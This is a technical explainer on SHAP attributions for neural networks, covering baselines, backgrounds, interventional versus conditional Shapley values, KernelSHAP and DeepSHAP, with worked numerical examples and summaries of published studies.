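# Baselines, feature dependence and interventional versus conditional Shapley values in SHAP explanations of neural networks

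## What does SHAP compute, and where do absent features come in?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining single predictions of machine learning models, and also the name of the Python library that implements them. SHAP gives each input feature a number, called its attribution, and the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and a reference prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They based it on the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

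In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) used 79 features, including age, sex and blood pressure, to train a neural network to predict whether a person would die within fifteen years. Suppose a network like this puts one man's risk at 40 per cent, while its average output over everyone in the data is 15 per cent. SHAP divides the 25-point difference among the 79 features. His age and blood pressure might each add points, while a good laboratory result might subtract a few. To calculate the share for age, SHAP has to compare the network's output when it has his age with its output when it does not. But a neural network cannot run with a feature missing, so we have to choose what to replace it with, and different choices give different attributions.

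### Sharing out one prediction

The explained input, x, is the input whose prediction we want to explain, and N is the set of its n features. A coalition S is a subset of N whose features are treated as present and all others as absent. A value function v assigns each coalition a number v(S), which represents the model's output when only the features in S are present.

Given v, the rest is arithmetic. Put the features in some order and add them one at a time. When the turn of feature i comes, some set S is already in place, and i's marginal contribution is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of i is the average of this difference over all n! orders:

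φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over all orders, with S the features that come before i

Many orders share the same S. Grouping them gives the other common form of the formula, a sum over coalitions S, each weighted by |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives both forms.

Shapley values for a model with two features can be computed by hand. Let f = x1·x2, let the explained input be (1, 1), and let an absent feature take the value 0. Then v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0, v({1}) = f(1, 0) = 0, v({2}) = f(0, 1) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = f(1, 1) = 1. If x1 enters first, it contributes 0 and x2 then contributes 1. If x2 enters first, it contributes 0 and x1 then contributes 1. Each feature's average contribution is therefore 1/2. Using only one order would be unfair because the feature that enters last would get all the credit, and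 averaging over both orders removes this dependence on order.

This rule is the only way of dividing v that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires that the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the value with every feature present minus the value with none. Symmetry requires that two features get equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. The dummy axiom requires that a feature gets zero if it adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, a feature's share in it is the sum of its shares in those two.

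Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a slightly different set of axioms, drawing on a 1985 proof by H. Peyton Young. Their "local accuracy" is efficiency for a model, and their "missingness" gives zero to a feature that is already missing from the explained input. Their "consistency" means that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions grow or stay the same, the feature's attribution does not shrink. Their uniqueness result holds for a given v, meaning a given way of turning coalitions into model inputs. The model f enters the formula only through v, and the axioms may fail for f itself.

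### Filling the gap

A cooperative game comes with v already defined, but for a model someone has to construct it. An ordinary neural network has no operation for "unknown". Each unit in its first layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results, so dropping a term from the sum is the same as setting that input to zero. Setting blood pressure to zero, for example, gives the network a reading of zero instead of marking the measurement as missing.

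One way out is to train a separate model for every coalition, as in a method for linear regression that Lundberg and Lee describe. For 79 features that would take 2⁷⁹ networks, about 6 × 10²³, and the result would describe how all those networks differ from one another when the question was about the one in use. The usual practice is to keep the one network and fill in the absent features. Write x_S for the explained input's values on the coalition, R for the remaining features, and X for a random input from the data. Three ways of filling in R are standard:

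- Single baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R), where b is one fixed reference input.
- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], where the absent features come from a background distribution without regard to x_S.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], where the absent features come from their distribution among inputs that share the values x_S.

Some papers call interventional values "marginal" and conditional values "observational". Sundararajan and Najmi call the items in the list Baseline Shapley, Random Baseline Shapley and Conditional Expectations Shapley, in that order. The word "interventional" comes from causal inference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, write the interventional value function as E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ], where "do" means setting the features in S directly and leaving the others as they were.

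The product model shows how much the results can differ. The model is still f = x1·x2 and the explained input is still (1, 1). The data consist of three equally likely rows: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

| Value function | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interventional | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
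| Conditional | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 7/12 | 1/12 |

For the v({1}) column, the interventional calculation sets x1 = 1 in all three rows, which gives (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 1), with outputs 0, 1 and 1 and a mean of 2/3. The conditional calculation keeps only the rows where x1 is already 1. The only such row is (1, 1), so the value is 1. The interventional calculation therefore uses an input, (1, 0), that doesn't appear in the data.

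If the features are independent, knowing x_S doesn't change the distribution of the others, so the interventional and conditional value functions coincide. If the features are dependent, the two usually give different Shapley values, but for some models they agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, states that they always differ under dependence. But if we drop the row (0, 1) from the data above, x1 and x2 become perfectly correlated, and both value functions then give each feature 1/4.

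### Defined one way, computed another

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional value function, E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], but the methods in their paper use approximations to it, which they derive within a few lines. They first assume that the features are independent, which gives the interventional value function, E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]. They then assume that the model is linear, which lets them move the average inside the function and write f(x_S, E[X_R]), a single baseline at the mean of the data.

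They describe both assumptions as optional simplifications. Neither is likely to hold for a neural network on real data, since features such as body measurements tend to vary together and few people would use a deep network to compute a linear function. The interventional version is attractive in practice because it needs only a sample of data and the ability to run the model, whereas the conditional version needs an estimate, for every coalition evaluated, of how the absent features are distributed given the present ones. Sundararajan and Najmi observed that the axiomatic case for SHAP had never covered the choice of conditional expectations as the value function, and that earlier work seemed to have applied the conditional version only with modifications. "SHAP value" has had two meanings since 2017, and SHAP plots usually show the interventional one.

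### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP works on any model because it uses only the model's outputs. It draws a coalition S of features, keeps the explained input's values for those features, and fills in the rest from each row of the background in turn. It then runs the network on the resulting inputs and averages the outputs to get v(S). After doing this for many coalitions, it fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from ones and zeros marking which features were present. The fitted coefficients are the attributions.

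An earlier method, LIME, also fits a simple linear model around one prediction, with weights its designers chose by judgement. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A coalition of s features out of n must have weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one or of three gets 1/4 and a coalition of two gets 1/8, so the regression leans on the nearly empty and the nearly full coalitions. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the fitted line has to pass exactly through v(∅) and f(x), which secures efficiency. In tests on two decision tree models, Lundberg and Lee found that the regression needed fewer model runs than an older sampling method for the same accuracy.

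A regression over all 2ⁿ coalitions returns the exact Shapley values of v, but this is infeasible with more than a few dozen features, so KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead. According to the SHAP documentation, the default number of coalitions is twice the number of features plus 2,048. For the 79-feature mortality network this is 2,206 coalitions, which with a background of 100 rows requires about 220,000 network runs to explain one person's prediction. Another default matters more for interpreting the results. Since version 0.47.0, the library's KernelSHAP keeps only ten features unless the user changes the setting, so at least 69 of the mortality network's attributions will be zero, even if the network uses those features.

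### Many baselines, one average

Chen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the interventional Shapley values for a background are the average of the single-baseline Shapley values over every row of that background. For each coalition S, the interventional v(S) is the mean of the single-baseline values f(x_S, b_R) over the rows b. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of coalition values with fixed weights, so averaging over rows before applying it gives the same result as averaging after.

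In the three-row example, the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2. The baseline (1, 1) is the explained input, so both features get 0. The baseline (0, 1) differs from the input only in x1, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0. The averages are 1/2 for x1 and 1/6 for x2, as in the table. An interventional explanation is therefore an average of separate comparisons, one with each background row. The conditional value function can't be split up this way, because the rows it uses change from one coalition to the next.

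Averaging the attributions can give a different result from averaging the inputs first. The mean of the three rows is (1/3, 2/3), and with that point as the single baseline, the product model's attributions are 5/9 and 2/9, which add up to 7/9. The interventional attributions add up to 2/3. For a linear model, both procedures give a feature with weight w an attribution of w times the difference between its value and its mean. For a neural network, the two procedures can give different results. The original DeepSHAP of 2017 used the mean input as its only reference, which Chen and colleagues treated as an error and corrected.

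### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP works only on neural networks and is much faster because it uses the network's internal structure. It extends DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares a network's activations on the explained input with those on a reference input. DeepSHAP takes each background row as the reference, runs the network on both inputs, and records the value at every neuron. It then works backwards from the output. At a linear step, each input's contribution is its weight times the change in its value. At a nonlinear step with one input, DeepSHAP multiplies what it passes back by the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Finally, it averages the results over the background rows, as the theorem allows.

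Suppose a single neuron computes 2·x1 + x2 − 1 and then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative results with zero. On the explained input (1, 1), the sum is 2 and the output is 2. On the baseline (0, 0), the sum is −1 and the output is 0. The output therefore rises by 2 while the sum rises by 3, a ratio of 2/3. DeepSHAP multiplies the linear contributions, 2 and 1, by this ratio and assigns the features 4/3 and 2/3. The exact Shapley values are 3/2 and 1/2. Both pairs satisfy efficiency because they add up to 2, the change in output, but DeepSHAP's split is slightly off because it scales both contributions by the same ratio to account for the bend in ReLU.

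In a deep network such errors can add up or cancel, and you can't tell from the attributions which has happened. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that DeepSHAP is not guaranteed to satisfy all the axioms that exact methods do. They recommended it for debugging models and finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they thought it might be better to run an exact method to completion or use a model that people can interpret directly.

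### What the library does by default

The SHAP library's main entry point, a class named Explainer, takes a model and a "masker", the component that fills in absent features. Most users with tabular data pass a table of background rows instead of a masker. The library then silently uses a masker called Independent, according to a code comment in *Exact explainer*, a worked example in SHAP's documentation. According to its SHAP reference page, Independent fills absent features from the background table and cuts the table down to 100 rows if it is longer. So the default is the interventional value function, over a background of at most 100 rows. Since version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library has logged a message when it drops background rows.

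The estimation method is a separate setting, which defaults to "auto". For a general model with tabular data, "auto" in an older copy of the SHAP source code meant an exact calculation for up to ten features and a permutation method for more. A user who passes in a neural network this way gets neither KernelSHAP nor DeepSHAP, which have to be called by name. The permutation method follows the Shapley formula by adding features one by one in a random order, then going through the same order in reverse. According to the SHAP documentation, one forward and one reverse pass give exact values for models in which features interact only in pairs. For other models, more random orders improve the estimate.

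DeepSHAP, implemented in the SHAP library as DeepExplainer, averages over background rows supplied by the user. Its documentation page recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows, because running time grows in proportion to the number of rows while the error in the estimated reference prediction falls only with the square root of that number. The page describes the procedure as an approximation to conditional expectations, following the 2017 definition. The page for SamplingExplainer, another estimator in the library, explicitly lists feature independence as an assumption. Someone who had read only the DeepExplainer page could easily mistake its output for conditional Shapley values, but both estimators fill absent features from the background regardless of the values of the present ones.

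## How does the choice of baseline or background change the attributions?

The product model f = x1·x2 is enough to show how far attributions can move when nobody touches the model or the explained input. The input is still (1, 1) and the prediction is still 1. Only the single baseline changes:

| Baseline | Reference prediction | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
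| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |

With (0, 1) as the baseline, x1 receives the entire attribution, and with (1, 0), x2 does. With (2, 2), the reference prediction is 4, and setting either feature to 1 lowers the output from 4 to 2 if that feature enters first, or from 2 to 1 if it enters last, so each feature's attribution is the average change, −3/2. Changing the baseline can therefore reverse the ranking of the two features or turn both attributions from positive to negative, even though efficiency holds in every row.

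For a general baseline (b1, b2), the formula is

attribution of x1 = (x1 − b1)(x2 + b2) / 2

and the same with the features swapped for x2. The first factor reflects a rule that holds for any model. Under a single baseline, a feature whose value equals the baseline's gets exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it. The second factor means that x1's attribution also depends on the baseline's value for x2.

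For a given input, the reference prediction determines only the sum of the attributions. The first three baselines all have a prediction of 0, so the attributions must add up to 1 each time, but the way this total is split among the features is completely different.

### When the mean is enough

The effect of the background is easiest to see in a linear model, where a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its background mean. Two backgrounds with the same feature means therefore give the same attributions, even if they differ in other ways.

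For the product model f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, the attributions depend on more than the mean of the background. Suppose one background has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and another has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both have the mean (1/2, 1/2), but for the input (1, 1), the first gives each feature an attribution of 1/4 and the second gives each 1/2. They differ because the formula includes the average of b1·b2 as well as the averages of b1 and b2, where b1 and b2 are the background values of the two features. For a neural network, the attributions can depend on many more properties of the background, including how widely each feature varies and which values occur together.

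Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, worked through a comparison with three features and the explained input (1, 1, 1). Two of their backgrounds have a mean of zero: a population of independent standard normal values, and the single baseline (0, 0, 0). For the linear function −2x1 + 1.5x2 + 0.5x3, both backgrounds give −2.00, 1.50 and 0.50. For the nonlinear function −2·sin(x1) + 1.5·|x2| + 0.125·x3², they disagree:

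| Background | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal population | −1.68 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Single baseline of zeros | −1.68 | 1.50 | 0.12 |

The absolute value of a standard normal variable averages about 0.8, so x2 = 1 is only slightly above average and its attribution is about 1.5 × 0.2. With a baseline of zero, its attribution is the full 1.5. The attribution of x1 stays the same because the sine function averages zero over a population symmetric around zero. Herren and colleagues also tried a narrow distribution centred on the explained input. All the attributions then fell to 0.05 or less in absolute value, because the background values were almost the same as the input.

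This function has no interactions between features, so each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's background values. Interactions make the dependence more complicated. Herren and colleagues analysed them with the functional ANOVA, which splits a model's output into the overall average, a main effect for each feature and an interaction effect for each group of features. A main effect is the average output with one feature set to its explained value, minus the overall average. An interaction effect is the average output with all the group's features set to their explained values, minus the overall average and the effects of every smaller subset of the group. If the background features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its main effect plus half of each two-way interaction that includes it, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

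Each of these effects is a difference between averages over the background, so the size of an interaction for a single prediction depends on the background as well as on the network. In the product model with baseline (0, 0), both main effects are 0 and the interaction is 1, which the two features split equally. With baseline (0, 1), the main effect of x1 is 1 and there is no interaction. With baseline (2, 2), each main effect is −2 and the interaction is 1, so each feature gets −2 + 1/2 = −3/2.

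### A background is a comparison

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) argued that attributions explain a prediction in contrast to the chosen reference inputs, and that many of the differences between methods result from different reference inputs. One of its examples is a version of the product model. A moving company's hiring model recommends an applicant only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In the invented pool of applicants, 90 per cent are men and 50 per cent are good lifters, all of whom are men. The task is to explain why the model recommends a particular male good lifter.

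With the applicant pool as the background, being male gets 0.05 and being a good lifter gets 0.45. If the background instead makes all four combinations of the two features equally likely, each feature gets 0.375. Merrick and Taly regarded the unequal split as an artefact of the input distribution, since the model treats the two features symmetrically. But the split makes sense under their own contrastive reading, because nine in ten of the other applicants are also men, so the applicant's sex hardly sets him apart. The small attribution to sex is a fair answer to "why him rather than a typical applicant?", but it is dangerous for somebody checking the model for discrimination. The model rejects every woman, and sex gets a small attribution because few women applied.

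Merrick and Taly warned that a uniform background can sample so heavily from irrelevant, outlying parts of the input space that it hides how the model behaves on ordinary cases.

The contrastive reading fits what social scientists know about explanation. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) cite a 2019 survey in which Tim Miller found that people explain things to each other through contrasts. Someone who asks why a loan application failed usually has an alternative in mind, such as a neighbour's application that succeeded. A SHAP user has to supply that alternative as a table of rows, and does so without thinking about it when accepting the default.

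Chen and colleagues used two backgrounds to explain a neural network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. With a background from the whole study population, age and sex had large attributions because the comparison included many younger people and many women. With a background of older men, the attribution for sex disappeared, the attribution for age shrank, and physical activity became much more important. Older men are less active than the general population, so an active man differs more from them. Chen and colleagues remarked that an epidemiologist would be unlikely to compare a 74-year-old man with the general population.

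### The main choices

Consider a bank's network that scores loan applicants for risk, and one applicant whom the bank has rejected. The usual backgrounds correspond to these questions:

| Background | Question about the rejected applicant |
|---|---|
| All zeros | Why this score rather than the score of an input of zeros? |
| Mean input | Why this score rather than that of someone average in every respect? |
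| Random training sample | Why this score rather than those of applicants in general? |
| Cluster centres | Why this score rather than those of a few summary applicants? |
| Chosen group | Why this score rather than those of, say, applicants of the same age? |
| Point on the decision boundary | What separates this applicant from a borderline case? |
| Counterfactuals | Why a rejection, when the bank accepted similar applicants? |
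| Real cases with near-average scores | Why is this score above average, compared with people who score about average? |

A baseline of zeros is easy to supply, and it makes sense where zero means "nothing there", but often zero means something else. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) pointed out a problem with features that record whether something is present (1) or absent (0). With a baseline of zeros, every 0 gets an attribution of zero. If a loan applicant has never defaulted, that fact can't count in their favour, even if the network relies on it. In the same way, an all-black baseline image gives black pixels an attribution of zero.

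If the features have been standardised, a baseline of zero represents an average applicant. But the average of a yes-or-no feature such as home ownership might be 0.6, a value no real applicant has. The output at the mean input also usually differs from the mean output. Hentschel (2026), in the July working paper *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, gives the regression example f = (x1 − 1)² + x2, where both features are independent and standard normal. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction at the mean input is 1. If an analyst wants to explain why a prediction differs from the average but uses the mean input as the baseline, the attributions add up to the wrong total. Collecting more data won't help, because the gap comes from the curvature of the model. Herren and colleagues cite advice from Google to use a single baseline only when there is an informative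 reference value.

If the background is a random sample of the training data, the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the training data, apart from sampling error. The sample consists of real people, but many of them may have little in common with the person asking. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) argues that a rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and that a comparison with the whole training set doesn't tell them. A background of only accepted applicants is better for this purpose, but it still includes people in completely different circumstances, such as homeowners with decades of credit history. The full sample's breadth is an advantage for a developer who wants to know what drives the network's scores across the whole customer base.

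Cluster centres mainly save computing time. The k-means algorithm groups the training rows and replaces each group with a central point, so a few dozen points can represent thousands of rows. A central point may match no real applicant, and using these points instead of the data changes the attributions, as the experiments below show.

Using a chosen group as the background makes the comparison easy to state, as with the older men. Chen and colleagues recommended forming groups by k-means on meaningful features that people cannot change, such as age and sex. The features that define the group then get small attributions because they hardly vary within it. They counted this as an advantage, since telling a patient that he is old and male doesn't help him. For an auditor it is a disadvantage, because a background of men gives sex an attribution of zero for every man, even if the network discriminates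 by sex.

#### Backgrounds chosen by their predictions

The remaining three choices start from the model's output. Izzo and colleagues define a neutral value as the output at which a decision flips, for example a predicted probability of 0.5. They use an input that produces this value as the baseline, so the attributions add up to the distance from the decision threshold. But many inputs produce the same output, and they can give different attributions. Suppose the product model accepts an input when x1·x2 is above 1/2. The points (1/2, 1), (1, 1/2) and (0.71, 0.71) all lie on the boundary, and for the explained input (1, 1) they give attributions of (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4).

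Izzo and colleagues therefore added a rule to treat the features evenly. For a network with a single layer, they set each feature to the same quantile p of its own distribution, or to 1 − p if its weight is negative. The output changes continuously from its minimum at p = 0 to its maximum at p = 1, so some p must give the neutral value. For deeper networks, they repeat the search backwards from the output layer, which produces several baselines. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, and they left regression models to later work.

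Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic datasets and a dataset of credit card defaults. As they removed features, the network's confidence fell steadily to zero on all the data only with the neutral baseline. This result is nearly guaranteed, because an input made up entirely of neutral values produces an output of 0.5, where this measure of confidence is zero. In a more demanding test, they replaced the highest-ranked features with averages, retrained the network and measured how much its performance dropped. Using a sample of the data as the baseline worked best on the synthetic datasets, and the neutral baseline worked best on the credit card data. They concluded that the two rank features equally well. The main argument for the neutral baseline is that its attributions add up to a total that is meaningful to the person making the decision.

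Albini and colleagues use counterfactuals as the background, which are inputs close to the explained one that lead to the opposite decision. Any method can generate them, but the tests used the 100 nearest training cases with a different prediction. They then simulated an applicant who acts on the explanation by changing only the one or few features with the largest adverse attributions, in a suggested direction, until the decision flips. They measured how far the applicant had to move within the distribution of each feature. On two credit datasets and one wine-quality dataset, the counterfactual background led to smaller changes more often than the training set or either of two backgrounds with the opposite outcome.

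Part of this advantage may come from the suggested directions. The counterfactual method supplied directions specific to each applicant, while the competing methods got one general direction per feature, which Albini and colleagues derived from correlations in the training data. The models were tree ensembles and the applicants' behaviour was assumed, so the result is little direct evidence about people reading explanations of neural networks. Each applicant also has a different background, so an attribution of 0.1 for income in one explanation isn't comparable with 0.1 in another. Methods that generate artificial counterfactuals instead of taking real cases need a good model of what realistic inputs look like, which Hentschel considers a serious obstacle when there are many features.

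Hentschel proposes using real cases whose predictions are close to the average prediction as the background. The procedure sorts the training rows by prediction, takes the 100 or so nearest the average, and shifts this window slightly until its mean prediction matches the average as closely as possible. Each row in this background is near the average, whereas a large random sample has the same reference prediction because its high and low scores average out.

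The regression example shows how much the selection matters. Hentschel averaged the attributions of each feature over a million explained inputs:

| Background | Mean attribution of x1 | Mean attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| One artificial point with an average prediction | 1.68 | −1.62 |
| Random sample of 100 rows | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 101 real rows with near-average predictions | 0.62 | −0.56 |

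The artificial point lies far from most of the data, which explains the two large numbers that nearly cancel. If the background were the entire population, both averages would be exactly zero, and the random sample's averages differ from zero only because of sampling error. The near-average rows give nonzero averages because typical inputs in this example have predictions below 2, and the rows that reach 2 tend to have a high x2. An input with an ordinary x2 therefore gets a negative attribution for that feature. Hentschel treats this as information that the full sample averages away, but it would confuse a user who expects ordinary values to get attributions near zero.

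The method also needs enough rows with predictions near the average. In the three-row example from the previous section, the product model's outputs are 0, 0 and 1, and none is close to their average of 1/3. A network that is confident about nearly every case would have the same problem. Hentschel proposes widening the window and reporting the remaining gap. Hentschel acknowledges that SHAP can still create unrealistic inputs when it combines these real rows with the explained input.

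### Drawing the rows again

Attributions also vary because of sampling error, which is separate from the choice of comparison population. Two analysts who both compare with the training data will get somewhat different attributions if they draw different rows from it. Drawing more rows reduces this difference but doesn't change the population, so a larger sample from the general population still won't give a comparison with older men.

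An interventional attribution is an average of single-baseline attributions, so halving its sampling error takes four times as many randomly drawn background rows. Merrick and Taly used the fact that it is an average to put confidence intervals on attributions. In the three-row example, the single-baseline attributions of x1 are 1/2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.41. With 100 random draws, the standard error is a tenth of that, about 0.04, for an attribution of 0.5. For x2, it is about 0.02 for an attribution of about 0.17. These errors are small enough to rank x1 above x2, but would be too large to rank two features whose attributions differed by 0.01.

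Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters in practice. They trained five kinds of model, including two kinds of neural network, on four main tabular datasets. They then held each trained model fixed, drew 100 background rows, explained the test cases, and repeated this with five different draws. Since the SHAP library cuts longer background tables to 100 rows by default, many users are in the same position. For each test case, Hwang and colleagues compared all ten pairs of runs. These are their results for FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data, with KernelSHAP and random backgrounds:

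| Dataset | Features | Test cases | Pairs with different leading feature | Pairs with different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious loan delinquency, the five runs disagreed on the most important feature for 67.7 per cent of the borrowers, even though the attributions changed only a little. Across all the datasets, the ordinary distance between two runs' lists of attributions almost never exceeded a reference level that Hwang and colleagues had set using random allocations. Only 6.7 per cent of the Give Me Some Credit borrowers become delinquent, and many attributions are small and close together, so a slight change is enough to reorder them. Someone who reads only the "main reason for refusal" could therefore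 see different reasons from two runs with similar attributions.

Attributions can vary between runs even when the model is highly confident in its prediction. One applicant in the German Credit data had a predicted probability of bad credit of 0.94, yet no two of the five runs gave the same top three features, and the attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

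Some of the variation in the German Credit results comes from sampling coalitions rather than from the background. The 16 features form 65,536 coalitions, and KernelSHAP had a budget of 1,024. Even with all 790 training rows as the background, the top three features differed in roughly 9 to 13 per cent of pairs for the two neural networks. The ten features of Give Me Some Credit form exactly 1,024 coalitions, all within the budget, so the redrawn rows are the likely cause of the variation there. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced disagreement over the top three from 49 to 19 per cent. By the square-root rule, that increase should cut the standard error to a quarter.

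Having many features makes the attributions less stable. Hwang and colleagues also used a heart arrhythmia dataset with 278 features and had KernelSHAP keep only ten of them, which is now the library's default. With random backgrounds, the leading feature differed in 36 to 38 per cent of pairs of runs. On average, about a third of the features in either run's set of ten appeared in both sets.

Hentschel found less variation for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Across 1,000 draws of 100 training images each, with the sampling of coalitions held fixed, the attributions typically differed by about 10 per cent of their usual size, and two runs shared about 92 per cent of their ten most important pixels. How much the attributions change when the background is redrawn appears to depend on the data and on how close together the leading attributions are, so it is worth checking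 for each application.

Reducing the variation between runs does not necessarily make the attributions more accurate. A fixed random seed or a single black image gives repeatable results, but the seed still selects one arbitrary draw. Cluster centres greatly reduce the differences between runs, but Hwang and colleagues found that the results could be consistently wrong. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data in 89 per cent of comparisons when the background was k-means centres, compared with 6 per cent for 100 random rows. The figure was 16 per cent for a more careful compression method, which selects real rows that together resemble the full dataset.

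### Choosing a background and reporting it

The tests used to compare backgrounds favour particular questions. Chen and colleagues tested a background of older men by replacing features with older men's average values, and attributions computed against older men did much better than attributions computed against everyone. Albini and colleagues scored explanations by how large a change was needed to reverse a decision, and a background of nearby cases with the opposite decision did best. These results are good evidence that a background suited to a question gives better answers to that question, but they don't rank backgrounds in general. Herren and colleagues doubt that anything could, because the background is part of the definition of the quantity that SHAP estimates.

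The question an explanation is meant to answer should determine the background. A random sample suits a developer who wants to know what moves the network's output across all its users. A doctor may want to compare a patient with others of the same age, and a rejected applicant may want a comparison with similar people whom the bank accepted. An auditor looking for discrimination needs a background in which the protected attribute varies enough for its effect to show up. For any of these backgrounds, it makes sense to use as many rows as the computing budget allows and then redraw them a few times. If the top features change order between draws, the explanation shouldn't present one of them as the main reason.

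Anyone who publishes SHAP attributions should also report how they selected the background, how many rows it has and its average prediction. For example, the statement "His age adds 12 points to his risk" is incomplete because it leaves out the comparison group. A fuller version is "Compared with 1,000 randomly chosen participants, whose average predicted risk is 15 per cent, his age adds 12 points." Another analyst can check this version, and the man can see whom he is being compared with.

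## Why do correlated features produce two different sets of Shapley values?

When features are correlated, the interventional and conditional value functions can give different attributions for the same model, input and background data. Knowing the value of one correlated feature changes what we should expect of the others, and only the conditional calculation accounts for this.

### A feature that the model ignores

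Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrated the difference with the model f(x1, x2) = x1, which does not depend on x2. Both features are binary and always equal, with half the data at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to 1/2.

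| Coalition S | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1/2 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only for {2}. The interventional calculation sets x2 = 1 in both kinds of row, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). The model uses only x1, so its outputs are 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2. The conditional calculation keeps only the rows where x2 is already 1. In those rows x1 is also 1, so the mean output is 1.

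With the interventional values, x1 adds 1/2 whether it enters first or second, and x2 always adds nothing, so the attributions are (1/2, 0). With the conditional values, whichever feature enters first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each feature is first in one of the two orders, so the attributions are (1/4, 1/4), and x2 gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. The dummy axiom allows this because it applies to v, and adding x2 to the empty coalition changes v.

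The conditional calculation gives f = x1 the same attributions as any other model with the same outputs on the data. The models x1, x2, x1·x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 have identical outputs on the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), so their conditional attributions are all (1/4, 1/4). Their interventional attributions are (1/2, 0) for x1, (0, 1/2) for x2, and (1/4, 1/4) for both x1·x2 and (x1 + x2)/2.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the features are not exact copies. Suppose they agree in 90 per cent of cases, with 0 and 1 still equally common in each, so that their correlation is 0.8. Among rows with x2 = 1, the average of x1 is 0.9, so v({2}) is 0.9. The conditional attributions become 0.3 for x1 and 0.2 for x2. The attribution of x2 shrinks in proportion to the correlation and reaches zero when the correlation is zero.

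### Two features in a linear model

In a linear model, we can calculate exactly how much credit moves. Let f = b1·x1 + b2·x2, where the two features follow a joint normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and correlation r. The expected value of one feature given the other is then r times the other's value. For example, if r is 0.8 and x1 is 1, the expected value of x2 is 0.8.

| Coalition S | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
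|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | b1·x1 | b1·x1 + r·b2·x1 |
| {2} | b2·x2 | b2·x2 + r·b1·x2 |
| {1, 2} | b1·x1 + b2·x2 | b1·x1 + b2·x2 |

In the interventional column, x1 adds b1·x1 in either order, so that is its attribution. In the conditional column, the order matters:

- If x1 enters first, it adds b1·x1 + r·b2·x1.
- If x1 enters second, it adds b1·x1 − r·b1·x2.

The average of the two is the conditional attribution:

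attribution of x1 = b1·x1 + (r/2)(b2·x1 − b1·x2)

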